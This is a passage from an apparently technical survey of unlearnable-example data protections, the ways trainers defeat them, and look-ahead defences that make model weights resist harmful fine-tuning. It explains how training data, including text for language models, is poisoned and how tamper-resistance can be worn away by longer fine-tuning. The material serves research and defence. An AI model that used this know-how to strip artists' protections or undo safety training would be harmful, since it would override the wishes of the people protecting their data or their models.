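Other countermeasures change the images instead of the training objective. Image Shortcut Squeezing, a 2023 method, uses greyscale conversion and JPEG compression. Greyscale conversion removes patterns that depend on colour, including those that vary slowly across a picture. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, which is where a protector is likely to hide noise. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024)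 tested the two separately on adversarial poisons. Greyscale left accuracy at 11.4%, and JPEG raised it to 84.6%.

Strong augmentation changes the training images at random, with heavier crops and colour changes than usual. This weakens the protective noise, which works only if it looks the same each time the network processes it. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a two-layer network. With the usual light augmentation or none, the network fitted over 99% of CIFAR-10 training images with error-minimising or robust noise, but only 57% of unaltered images. With strong augmentation, it fitted about 27% of each of the three sets, so the noise no longer gave it an easy way to predict the label.

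They then combined strong augmentation with extra noise that is hard for the two-layer network to fit. Against error-minimising noise, the extra noise alone gave 10.72% accuracy, augmentation alone gave 75.62%, and the two together gave 88.01%. Computing the extra noise on a two-layer network is over three times faster than on a ResNet-18.

Purification relies on a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing random noise step by step. To clean a protected image, the trainer adds enough random noise to hide the protective pattern, then lets the model remove both. This works because protective noise looks unlike anything in natural images. But the diffusion model must already have learned what natural images look like from suitable unprotected pictures. AVATAR is a purification method of this kind, while UEraser uses strong augmentation.

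The first three columns of results in the next table come from Zhu and colleagues, and the last comes from Wang and colleagues. Adversarial poisons are a type of error-maximising noise.

| Countermeasure | Error-minimising noise | Robust error-minimising noise | Error-maximising noise | Adversarial poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.09% | 25.30% | 7.19% | 9.5% |
| Adversarial training | 84.00% | 81.06% | 84.75% | 81.0% |
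| Image Shortcut Squeezing | 85.24% | 83.84% | 84.36% | 81.7% |
| UEraser | 86.37% | 78.39% | 47.46% | 68.0% |
| Strong augmentation plus extra noise | 88.01% | 79.28% | 61.19% | – |
| AVATAR | – | – | – | 87.7% |

Robust noise was designed to withstand adversarial training, but compression and greyscale recover almost 84% accuracy with very little computation. Adversarial training also does much better here than in Fu and colleagues' tests, which used radii no larger than 4/255. The difference is probably due to a larger radius. Wang and colleagues, for example, used 8/255 in their adversarial training.

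Error-maximising noise resists augmentation best, possibly because it contains real features of other classes, which survive cropping and recolouring about as well as the image does. It has no such advantage against JPEG compression or purification.

None of these countermeasures restores the accuracy of about 95% that unaltered data would give. A gap of 7 to 15 points puts a company competing on accuracy at a disadvantage, but the data is still far from useless.

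### Training without labels

A trainer can also withhold the labels for most of training. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar features for two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of the same image, and different features for different images. The trainer uses the labels only afterwards, to fit a simple linear classifier to those features. Noise that works by predicting the label has much less influence on the first, longer stage.

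With SimCLR, a common contrastive method, Wang and colleagues reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise and 88.6% with robust noise, compared with 91.3% on unaltered data. The synthetic noise that Yu and colleagues generated without using the images protected least, at 90.6%. Adversarial poisons held accuracy to 48.4%. SimCLR needed 1,000 passes through the data, compared with 200 for ordinary training, so the main drawback for the trainer is the extra computation.

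To explain these differences, Wang and colleagues compared the trained network's features for clean and altered images. They measured how close the features of two versions of the same picture were and how evenly the features of different pictures spread out. Across 16 protections, SimCLR's accuracy on clean images was lower when clean and altered data differed more on these measures (correlations of −0.82 and −0.88). If clean and altered images have similar features, a classifier fitted to the altered images also works on clean ones.

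In their own protections, they add the heavy crops and colour changes of contrastive learning to the protector's simulated training. They judge a protection by the highest accuracy the trainer reaches across ordinary training and four contrastive methods. That accuracy is 53.8% with adversarial poisons and 35.5% with UT-AAP, their improved version of those poisons. With AUE, another of their methods, it is 58.6%. They made AUE and UT-AAP in under three hours on one graphics card, while an earlier protection against contrastive learning took 48 hours.

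The improvement does not carry over to the other countermeasures. JPEG compression followed by ordinary training recovered 84.9% accuracy on AUE data and 84.0% on UT-AAP data. AVATAR recovered 85.0% and 86.6%. The protector had prepared for more training methods, but the trainer could still pick one outside that set.

### Detecting protected data

Because the noise is easier to fit than real photographs, a trainer can recognise a protected dataset before using much compute on it. Zhu and colleagues train a very simple network on the data and flag the data as protected if training accuracy exceeds 70%. A linear classifier fitted 46.53% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 training images, 99.99% of those with error-minimising noise and 78.49% of those with robust noise. This classifier was fitted to the altered images, which are all a trainer has, whereas Yu and colleagues had fitted linear classifiers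 to the noise alone.

For one kind of class-wise noise, there is a proof. Suppose each class has its own random pattern in which every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε. A linear classifier can score an image for each class by multiplying it with that class's pattern and adding up the results. The pattern contributes dε² to the score of its own class, where d is the number of pixel values. On CIFAR-10 this is 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3.0, and the picture's content usually contributes less because it has nothing to do with the random signs. With N images and C classes, the classes are linearly separable with probability at least

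1 − NC(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32)).

The bound is loose. On CIFAR-10 it is far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. For a dataset with the same number of images and classes, the bound would become positive only if the images were at least about 290 by 290 pixels. In practice, the classifier got 49,963 of the 50,000 altered images right.

A second test relies on the noise being a strong feature. The trainer adds half the full pixel range to every pixel value, trains on the result, and checks accuracy on held-out images without the shift. Accuracy was 42.12% for unaltered data, because the shift ruins the ordinary features, and 100% for data with error-minimising noise. When the trainer subtracted the same amount instead, the test still detected error-minimising and robust noise when only 60% of the images contained it.

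Both tests evaluate a whole dataset and cannot flag individual images. A trainer whose dataset is flagged can apply a countermeasure or, as some protectors want, discard the data.

### Protections of 2025 and 2026

Newer protections are mostly designed to resist particular countermeasures. Armor (2026) is meant to survive data augmentation, and KBS (2025) hides its shortcut in spatial frequencies chosen to withstand filtering. Zhang and colleagues' August 2026 survey classifies 48 methods and places both among the nine that resist image transformations. Another 11 resist some change in the training method, such as adversarial training or contrastive learning, and three resist purification. The survey labels the remaining 25 "non-adaptive".

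Each method has only one label, which shows the kind of test it was given, so Armor's place in the table is no evidence that it would withstand adversarial training or a diffusion model. Because a trainer needs only one countermeasure that works, a protection that blocks augmentation but not JPEG compression or purification would help its user little.

Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how much extra data, computation or queries a trainer needs to get a usable model, not only whether protection prevents learning completely. These amounts are small in the CIFAR-10 results above. Image Shortcut Squeezing takes almost no computation, and in the two groups' tests it brings accuracy above 80% for all but two protections. It reaches only 67% against class-wise noise made of uniform patches. The other exception is a protection aimed at adversarial training, where accuracy drops from 83% to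 77%.

### Photographs altered once

A protection that beats every known countermeasure can still fail later. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) points out that a person alters a photograph once, before posting it, and cannot change the copies that others have already collected. A trainer can keep those copies for years. Suppose a company finds a training method in 2025 that copes with every alteration people used before 2023. It can train on photographs from before 2023 and ignore newer ones. Better noise in 2026 would not protect the old photographs, so this is not an arms race in which each side catches up in turn.

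The noise must therefore defeat every future training method for as long as the person stays recognisable. Faces stay recognisable for a long time, since a system trained on photographs of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30. Data that lose their value within months would be easier to protect.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two public tools, LowKey and Fawkes, the second of which had been downloaded more than 500,000 times by April 2021. Both tools add adversarial noise, computed on surrogate models, to photographs. The face recognition systems in the tests used a pretrained network to turn each photograph into a list of features, then gave a new photograph the name of the closest stored one. In each of 20 trials, the researchers altered all the stored photographs of one of the 530 celebrities in the data and measured how often the system failed to recognise that person in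 new, unaltered photographs.

The tools worked against one ordinary system, which failed 55–77% of the time on protected people and 8% of the time on others. The researchers then varied what the trainer knew.

A trainer who can run the tools can produce altered versions of other people's photographs and teach a network to recognise a person from either version. A network trained this way on 265 people failed no more often on protected people than on anyone else. This is easier than adversarial training, because the noise is fixed and cannot adapt to the network. A separate network, trained on photographs of only 25 people, detected altered photographs from both tools with 99.8% precision and recall. Such detection could also expose people who use these tools to police interest.

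A trainer who knows nothing about the protection tools can wait for better networks. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, protected people only against the network it had used as a surrogate. An update in April 2021 made a newer network fail every time, but did not work against MagFace, published the month before. The update also left the old noise on photographs already online. When half of a person's photographs carried the old noise and half the new, even the network that the update targeted failed only 6% of the time.

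LowKey did better. It worked against MagFace and the older face networks, but not against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose image model, that the researchers had adapted to faces. That version failed 16% of the time on people using LowKey and about 8% on others.

These dates support the argument less than they seem to. MagFace came out before the Fawkes update, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey, so the tests show that a different technique can defeat a protection even when it is not newer than the protection. The CLIP result also took some tuning. Adapting CLIP to faces removed most of its resistance to LowKey, and the researchers restored it by averaging the adapted weights with the original ones. Finding a mix that was both accurate and resistant meant testing against LowKey, which a trainer who had never heard of LowKey could not have done.

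An experiment with ordinary photographs better isolates the effect of time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed adversarial examples against four image networks available in 2015, then tested them on later networks. A network from December 2015 classified 8% of the altered pictures correctly, and one from October 2020 classified 57% correctly. On unaltered pictures, the two scored 76% and 83%. Progress was uneven, but the later networks generally resisted much better, although nobody had trained them against these particular examples.

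Resisting protection can reduce the trainer's accuracy on everyone else's photographs. The researchers avoided most of that loss by running the most accurate system first and using the resistant one only when the first system's confidence fell below a threshold. They set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of unaltered photographs needed both systems.

Adding secret randomness to each user's noise might stop a trainer from learning to undo it by running the tool, though no tool managed this at the time. It would not help against a trainer who waits for better recognition methods. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws against invasive face recognition, because altering photographs cannot protect them. Their tests used tidy collections and one protected person at a time, which may have helped the trainer. The argument that users must act first while trainers can wait does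 not depend on those details, but it assumes that recognition methods keep improving in ways that weaken old noise.

### Partial coverage

Most people already have unaltered photographs online. In Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' tests, a single unaltered photograph among a person's altered ones greatly reduced the protection, which makes sense when the system looks for the closest match. A trainer could also use only photographs posted before the first protection tools appeared.

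Coverage matters just as much for networks trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues left a random part of CIFAR-10 unaltered and trained on the mixture:

| Share of images altered | Accuracy with AUE | Accuracy with UT-AAP |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.9% | 29.7% |
| 95% | 75.6% | 84.2% |
| 90% | 82.2% | 89.2% |
| 80% | 87.6% | 91.2% |

The two-input classifier from the previous section shows why so few unaltered images have such a large effect. Suppose 5% of the examples are unaltered. After the first step, the classifier relies on the background and fits the altered examples almost perfectly, so they produce very little gradient. It still gets half of the unaltered examples wrong, and these continue to increase the content weight. In the second step, the unaltered examples supply two-thirds of that increase. Within 15 steps the classifier gets all four unaltered combinations right, which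 it never does when every example is altered.

The shortcut can still work if the noise covers a whole class, as in Yu and colleagues' test on a single class. The protection breaks when altered and unaltered images share a label, because a model can then no longer use the noise to classify all of them.

A network trained on a mixture of altered and unaltered images can reach high accuracy without learning anything from the altered ones. To check for this, Fu and colleagues also trained on the unaltered images alone. They altered 80% of CIFAR-10 with robust noise and used adversarial training at 2/255. The 10,000 unaltered images alone gave 83.37% accuracy, and adding the 40,000 altered ones gave 82.98%, so the trainer had a good model but had gained nothing from the protected data. At 4/255, adding the protected images raised accuracy from 79.41% to 88.09%, so they had become useful. This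 change in accuracy matters to a person who only wants their own pictures to contribute nothing, whereas a data owner who wants the whole model to fail needs the overall accuracy to be low.

Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, went after that second goal. They argue that the usual bilevel problem works against itself when some data are unaltered, because the inner loop lowers the loss on clean images while the outer loop tries to raise it on images of the same kind. Their method gives the protector a different target. It trains a deliberately bad "destination" model, using wrong labels for the protector's share of the data, and adjusts the noise so that training on correctly labelled, altered images leads to similar weights. If θ(t) are the weights from the altered data and φ(t) those of the destination model, each update of the noise tries to lower

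‖φ(t+1) − θ(t+1)‖² / ‖φ(t+1) − φ(t)‖².

The denominator keeps the objective useful late in training, when the weights barely move.

With 80% of CIFAR-10 altered, this noise limited accuracy to 60.2%, while seven earlier protections left it between 86% and 94%. Adversarial training raised accuracy only to 63.4%. But these results required changing pixels by up to 25/255, about a tenth of the full range and three times the usual limit. At a limit of 8/255, accuracy was 90.9%, no better than with the earlier protections. When only 20% of the images were altered, accuracy was 88.4% even at the larger limit.

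A trainer who collects images from several places can also train a separate model on each source and test it on clean images. This test identified the altered sources every time. Yu and Sakuma reply that the trainer needs extra computation and then discards the protected data, so the protection has at least hampered its use. Discarding the data may leave the trainer better off, since Fu and colleagues reached about 83% accuracy using only 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

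## Does data protection survive when training starts from a pretrained model?

Most of the networks in the experiments above started from random weights, so everything they learned about cats and ships came from the protected images. Most trainers now fine-tune a pretrained model instead, such as a language model or an image classifier that already recognises a thousand kinds of object. Training then starts from useful weights θ0, which a protector who controls only the data cannot change.

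### Pretrained image classifiers

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how pretraining affects data protection in *When Priors Backfire*. They took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, gave it a new final layer for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and fine-tuned all its weights on protected images (ε = 8/255). The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Protection | Random starting weights | Pretrained on ImageNet |
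|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Game-theoretic noise | 13.25% | 23.17% |

Huang and colleagues published the 16.42% figure in 2021 for class-wise noise, so the two columns probably come from different sets of runs. The gaps are too large for that to matter much. Game-theoretic noise is only an apparent exception, since a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42% on it.

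Two further experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining causes the protection to fail. When they replaced the pretrained layers with randomly initialised ones, one layer at a time, accuracy fell steadily. They also found that when they trained on images with error-minimising noise, the weights of a randomly initialised network barely moved, but those of a pretrained network moved about as far as they did on unaltered images.

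The two-input classifier from the earlier shortcut example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose training starts from the weights produced by ten steps on unaltered data, which are 2.26 for the content and 0 for the background. The classifier already gets the altered examples right, with a loss of 0.099, so learning the shortcut can reduce the loss only slightly. Ten steps on altered data move the weights to 2.52 and 0.76, and the classifier still gets all four unaltered examples right. When training started from zero weights, the same ten steps produced a classifier that got half of them wrong. In principle, the shortcut would still override the content eventually, but here that would take more than 10²⁷ steps.

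The example is unusually favorable to the trainer because the classifier has already learned the exact task. ImageNet pretraining supplies features that suit CIFAR-10, but the final layer that turns them into labels still has to be trained, so the noise can still interfere somewhat.

### BAIT

A natural fix is to design the noise on a pretrained surrogate. Li and colleagues tried this with existing methods and gained little. Accuracy fell from 61.82% to 59.84% with error-minimising noise, and from 74.46% to 56.08% with the robust version. A pretrained surrogate, like any well-trained one, already has low loss, so the noise has little left to remove.

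Their own method, BAIT, sets the noise a harder task. Let xᵢ be an image of class i and δᵢ the noise for that class. BAIT solves

minimise E[L(f(xᵢ + δⱼ; θ), j)] over δ, for classes j ≠ i,

where θ minimises E[L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), i)].

The lower line simulates the trainer, who adds each class's noise to its own images and fits them to their correct labels. The upper line replaces that noise with another class's. The network should then classify a picture of a dog with the noise for cats as "cat", so the noise has to outweigh the image's content even in a network that recognises dogs.

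This is a true bilevel problem, unlike the min-min problem behind error-minimising noise. Li and colleagues approximate it by training a copy of the surrogate for one step, measuring the upper-level loss on the updated copy, and then updating the noise. They start with the wrong class that the surrogate ranks as most plausible, move on to random classes, and finish with the least plausible one. Accuracy was 23.68% with noise from the first stage alone, 20.60% after two stages and 14.40% after all three.

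BAIT also worked when the trainer's network had been pretrained on a different dataset. Noise designed on ImageNet weights limited a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 to 20.58% accuracy. BAIT was less effective on harder data. When noise computed on CIFAR-10 was applied to a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 24.22%, well above the 1% expected by chance but below the 38% to 59% reached under earlier protections.

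Li and colleagues tested BAIT against three kinds of augmentation and JPEG compression. It withstood all but the heaviest compression, which raised accuracy from 14.40% to 68.08%. They discount this result because such compression visibly damages the images. That may not matter to someone training a classifier, since the same compression on unprotected images still gave 73.95%. BAIT also uses one pattern per class, so a single leaked original would presumably reveal the pattern for its class.

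### Early layers as a filter

Trainers often freeze part of a pretrained network to save computation. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) varied which of a ResNet-18's four blocks stayed frozen during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered data | Error-minimising noise | Robust error-minimising noise | Autoregressive noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 93.40% | 18.47% | 17.25% | 13.91% |
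| Pretrained, last two blocks frozen | 93.42% | 43.15% | 24.83% | 12.41% |
| Pretrained, first block frozen | 95.21% | 55.48% | 29.38% | 33.61% |
| Pretrained, first two blocks frozen | 90.54% | 64.93% | 45.76% | 79.27% |

Freezing the early blocks helps the trainer most. To find out why, Wang and colleagues followed the noise through the network. If Φ(x) stands for the features at some layer, the share of them that the noise changes is

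‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖.

In a network trained from scratch on protected data, this share grew from layer to layer. In the pretrained network with frozen early layers, it stayed small. The features of an image and its altered version had a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two blocks. The later layers, which were still being trained, therefore received nearly the same input from an altered image as from the original.

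Wang and colleagues attribute the filtering to spatial frequency. Natural images have most of their energy in gradual changes across the picture, and pretrained early layers respond mainly to these changes. Protective noise has relatively more energy in fine detail.

This comparison changes two things at once, since the early layers are both pretrained and unable to adapt to the noise. A further experiment by Wang and colleagues helps separate the two effects. They pretrained networks with extra classifiers attached to the early layers, which pushes those layers towards features that identify objects, and then froze them as before. As they gave the extra classifiers more weight in pretraining, accuracy with error-minimising noise rose from 66.47% to 80.57%. So the quality of the early features matters, not only whether they are frozen.

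Noise computed for a specific set of frozen weights did better, but only against those weights. Accuracy was 28% when the trainer used the same ImageNet weights and 45% or more with others. To avoid this dependence, Wang and colleagues propose noise that keeps the early features statistically close to those of a natural image and disrupts learning deeper in the network. With an ImageNet-pretrained network and frozen early layers, this noise limited CIFAR-10 accuracy to 32.96%, against 46.88% for the best of seven earlier methods, which did not include BAIT. Accuracy rose to 55.29% with the most strongly filtered early layers.

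### Artists' protections

Tools that protect artists have targeted fine-tuning from the start. Someone who wants to imitate an illustrator can fine-tune an image generator such as Stable Diffusion on a few of the illustrator's pictures. In generators of this kind, an encoder compresses each picture into a shorter code, and a second network, the denoiser, learns to remove noise from these codes. Glaze and Mist alter a picture so that the encoder gives it the code of a picture in another style. Anti-DreamBooth, which is meant to prevent fake personal photographs but also works on artworks, instead alters pictures to raise the denoiser's error.

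Many people fine-tune the same few public generators, so a protector can design the noise on the model a trainer is likely to use. This should make protection tools stronger than if the noise were designed on a stand-in, but in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found them brittle. Glaze lost much of its effect when they replaced its developers' fine-tuning script with a standard one. The standard script differed mainly in software library, model and settings, and made no attempt to get around the protection.

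Hönig and colleagues then tested all three tools against four ways of countering the noise, which ranged from adding a little random noise to purifying the pictures with a diffusion model. For each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated images for ten prompts. Crowd workers compared each image with one from a model fine-tuned on unprotected pictures and judged which looked better and which was closer to the artist's style. With the best countermeasures, they could not distinguish the images in quality from those made with unprotected art. The study used crowd workers because most of the artists approached did not want to take part in research that exposed weaknesses in the tools, but lay judgements are still relevant because lay people buy art.

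Updated versions of Mist and Glaze released after the study did no better. After Hönig and colleagues disclosed their results, Glaze's developers released version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods in the paper. It cannot protect pictures that artists had already posted, a problem Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had also found with photographs of faces.

In 2025 Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, which reconstructs the added pattern from a protected picture, flags the picture if the reconstruction holds enough information, and subtracts the reconstruction. LightShed works on several families of protection, including Glaze, and on combinations of them. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that it relies on protective patterns being more regular than the pictures they are added to.

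LightShed must train on pairs of clean and protected images, which anyone can make with a public protection tool. This weakness is hard to remove because artists can't use a tool that its developers keep secret. Secrecy might not be enough anyway. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) tests general-purpose image models, which don't need such pairs.

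### Unlearnable text

A pixel can change by 3% of its range without anyone noticing, but changing a word means replacing it with another, which readers notice. This also makes the best change harder to compute. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, and the protector can compute which direction of change in those numbers would lower the loss. But there may be no word in that direction, so early methods scored every word in the vocabulary by how well it matched and substituted the best one. That requires a surrogate model and a great deal of computation.

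RegText avoids both. Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), who introduced it in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, look for words that are rare but strongly tied to one label, such as the name of an admired director in positive film reviews. They rank each word w for label y by

log₂[ p(w, y)³ / (p(w) p(y)) ] − 2 log₂(1 + F),

where p(w, y) is the probability that word and label occur together and F is the number of times the word occurs. The first term favours words that go with the label and the second penalises common ones, so "good" ranks below the director. RegText then inserts the top-ranked words at random places in the texts of that class. On film reviews it uses a single word per class.

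A pretrained language model can often do a task before any fine-tuning, so evaluations need to compare a model fine-tuned on protected text with both the original model and one fine-tuned on unaltered text.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Unaltered text | RegText |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, film reviews | 91.6% | 97.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 72.9% | 96.7% | 82.0% |
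| GPT-4o-mini, news topics | 77.9% | 98.0% | 83.5% |
| Mistral-7B, mixed positive/negative tasks | 15.4% | 66.1% | 57.9% |

Across the 18 combinations of model and task, fine-tuning on protected text made the model worse in nine and better in nine. RegText's choice of words only partly explains the declines. On the mixed tasks, RegText's words lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 19 points, and random words in the same positions lowered it by 11.

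Java and colleagues tested two countermeasures on that model. Random synonyms and misspellings increased the fine-tuning gain from about 12.5 points to 18.5, compared with 29.4 for text without the inserted words that was treated the same way. Putting clean examples in the prompt did not help. They did not test whether a trainer could find the inserted words by counting, which seems feasible when one rare word appears in most reviews of a class.

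RegText needs a small set of labels to attach its words to. When Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied it to six sets of exam questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks, it cost the trainer 1.8 points on average. Their own method, *TextCloak*, has a language model rewrite the questions and leave the answers alone. Each round goes as follows:

1. The rewriting model produces four versions of a small batch of questions.
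2. For each version, a fresh copy of a surrogate, Qwen3-8B, takes one LoRA fine-tuning step on it.
3. The surrogate's loss on a few clean held-out questions becomes the reward, minus penalties if the rewrite strays from the original meaning or reads unnaturally.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewriting model more likely to produce the versions that scored above the group's average.

This returns to the original bilevel problem, with the test loss as the outer objective. Reinforcement learning needs only the final score of each simulated run, so the protector need not differentiate through the training. However, each simulated run lasts only one step.

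| Qwen3-8B on | Before fine-tuning | Unaltered text | TextCloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% |

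The average falls from 69.4% to 51.7%, but two datasets account for most of the drop. On MATH, the trainer keeps about three-quarters of the gain from fine-tuning, and the HumanEval difference is about two problems out of 32.

Some of the large drops may not reflect lost knowledge. Phi-4, another of the nine models, scored 19.0% on ARC-Challenge after training on protected text and 64.9% after training on unaltered text. It had scored 18.6% before any fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing among four options. Scores that low probably mean the model gave its answers in a form the test did not accept.

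TextCloak's protection largely held against changes of case and punctuation, paraphrasing and adversarial training, though adversarial training helped the trainer most. When only 200 of 1,000 training questions were protected and the rest came unaltered from a similar dataset, accuracy on ARC-Challenge still fell from 91.2% to 40.8%. Most image protections fail with far fewer unaltered examples, so TextCloak seems to do something closer to damaging abilities the model already had. Another group needs to repeat the result, because so few questions caused it.

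### Pictures with questions

Vision-language models learn to answer questions about pictures from both the pictures and the text, so altering only one leaves the other to learn from. *To See is Not to Learn*, by Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), introduces MMGuard, which adds noise within 8/255 to the picture and a few trigger words to the question. It also manipulates attention, the weighting that sets how much each word or picture patch contributes to the next word of the answer. One version makes the surrogate's answers draw on the trigger words and the most heavily altered patches. Another only requires the attention to differ from attention on clean data.

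When the protector knew the trainer's model, fine-tuning on protected data often brought little or no gain. On five models the protector did not know, protection mostly lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 points compared with fine-tuning on unaltered data. A Llama model's accuracy at reading text in photographs rose from 14.5% before fine-tuning to 82.0% with unaltered data and 76.0% with protected data, so it kept about nine-tenths of the gain. Purifying both pictures and text reduced the accuracy loss to under 4 points. Adversarial training was a poor choice for the trainer because it lowered accuracy on unaltered data by about 28 points on one dataset and 20 on another.

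The trigger words are also easy to notice. Raters gave the protected questions 2.0 out of 3 for naturalness, compared with 2.86 for the originals. TextCloak's rewrites, by contrast, scored almost as well as unaltered text.

### What the trainer already has

With random starting weights, a protection that leaves a network at chance has denied the trainer everything. A trainer with a pretrained model can test the result on a few clean examples and, if it is worse than the original, go back to the original. An accuracy of 14% or 38% is then no worse for the trainer than no gain at all. What the protector can take away is at most

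M(A(θ0, D)) − M(θ0),

the improvement that unaltered data would have brought. For GPT-4o-mini on film reviews this is six points.

Starting from a pretrained model also reduces the amount of clean data a trainer needs. In Li and colleagues' tests, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 67.57% accuracy with 5,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Adding 45,000 images protected by BAIT raised accuracy to 71.88%, and adding the same number protected by error-minimising noise raised it to 77.28%. So the protected images also improved accuracy, unlike those in Fu and colleagues' test at the smaller adversarial radius.

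Better pretraining is likely to widen the gap. Li and colleagues found that newer transformer-based image networks resisted protective noise more than older designs did, and one earlier protection left them above 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That leaves data owners to protect what pretraining could not have supplied, such as a private person's face, an unknown illustrator's style or the contents of a medical record. The text experiments measured skill at general tasks, so they give little evidence about whether a model would learn a name or a diagnosis from a protected document.

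## How do developers train a model against a simulated fine-tuner?

Protecting a model's weights is a bilevel problem like the one for data, except that the developer changes the starting weights instead of the training inputs:

- Data owner: choose δ so that A(θ0, D + δ) performs poorly on unaltered inputs, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.
- Developer: choose θ0′ so that A(θ0′, D) performs poorly at the harmful task, with θ0′ itself still useful.

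No perturbation budget limits the change to the weights, since they don't have to look right to anyone. The developer instead adds a term for usefulness:

minimise L_use(θ0′) + λ · E[R(A(θ0′, D))] over θ0′.

Here L_use is the loss on ordinary tasks and D is harmful data. R is a second loss, measured after the simulated fine-tuning, that is low when the model is still harmless. The simplest R is the negative of the harmful loss L_h. E averages over several simulated fine-tuning procedures, and λ sets the weight of resistance relative to usefulness. The outer loop now adjusts θ0′ instead of δ.

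*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) calls methods of this form look-ahead defences. The methods differ in the fine-tuning they simulate, their choice of R, and how they compute the outer gradient.

### The outer gradient

Suppose the simulated trainer takes K steps of gradient descent on the harmful loss, from θ(0) = θ0′ to θ(K). By the chain rule, the gradient of R with respect to the released weights is

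(I − ηH(0)) (I − ηH(1)) ⋯ (I − ηH(K−1)) · ∇R(θ(K)),

where H(t) again holds second derivatives, here those of the harmful loss. The last factor says how the fine-tuned weights should change. The product in front translates this into a change in the released weights.

Full unrolling computes the whole product. Henderson and colleagues did this in 2023 for their self-destructing models, with a method called meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). They used a software library that keeps the simulated run in memory and differentiates through it. Full unrolling was feasible because their language model was tiny.

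The first-order approximation replaces every factor in the product with the identity matrix I. The developer computes the gradient at the fine-tuned weights and applies it directly to the released weights, without computing second derivatives. The approximation is reasonable when the steps are small and few, because each factor is then close to I. In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the approximation for image models and acknowledged that it may make the method less accurate.

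Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) derived the same update differently in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), they write the fine-tuned weights as θ0′ + c, where c is the total change made by the simulated trainer. They then use a straight-through estimate, which treats c as a constant when computing the gradient, even though c depends on θ0′.

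PATCHER, a method from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), goes further and keeps the same c, called the attack vector, for many outer updates. The developer then doesn't have to simulate a new fine-tuning run for every update, but c becomes outdated as the released weights change.

These approximations don't save a data owner as much computation as they save a model developer. The final weights are the released weights plus the updates from training, so the developer still has a useful gradient after dropping every H. A pixel affects the final weights only through the training gradients, and calculating how those gradients depend on the pixel already requires second derivatives.

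### A quadratic example

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and harmful loss ½(θ − θh)², where θh is the best value for the harmful task. The developer releases the model at a distance of 10 from θh, and the trainer uses a learning rate of 0.01. Each step reduces the distance by 1%, so after t steps the distance is 10 × 0.99ᵗ.

| Steps | Distance from θh | Harmful loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 |
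| 64 | 5.26 | 13.8 |
| 100 | 3.66 | 6.7 |
| 500 | 0.066 | 0.002 |

A developer who simulates 100 steps and wants the loss to stay above 5 would be satisfied with this model, but a trainer who continues to 500 steps removes almost all of the loss. To keep the loss at 6.7 after 500 steps, the developer would have to start at a distance of 557 instead of 10, which would presumably make the model much less useful. Each time the developer doubles the distance, the trainer needs only 69 more steps.

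The learning rate matters as much as the number of steps. With a rate of 0.05, the loss falls to 0.07 in 64 steps.

In this example, the exact outer gradient after K steps is 0.99ᴷ times the first-order approximation. The approximation is therefore too large by a factor of 1.9 at 64 steps and 152 at 500 steps, because by then the starting weight hardly affects the final one. With one weight, this error changes only the size of the update, but with billions of weights it can also make the direction wrong, since the released weights still affect the result in some directions and not in others.

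Real loss surfaces are not quadratic and can have plateaus, where the slope is close to zero and gradient descent makes little progress. Developers hope the outer loop will find a plateau, but they have to test whether it extends beyond the simulated steps.

### Tests on small models

Henderson and colleagues ran an experiment with biographies in which they blocked the task of predicting gender and kept the task of predicting profession. They first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their". Otherwise, a network with random weights could learn to predict gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, which would leave almost nothing to block.

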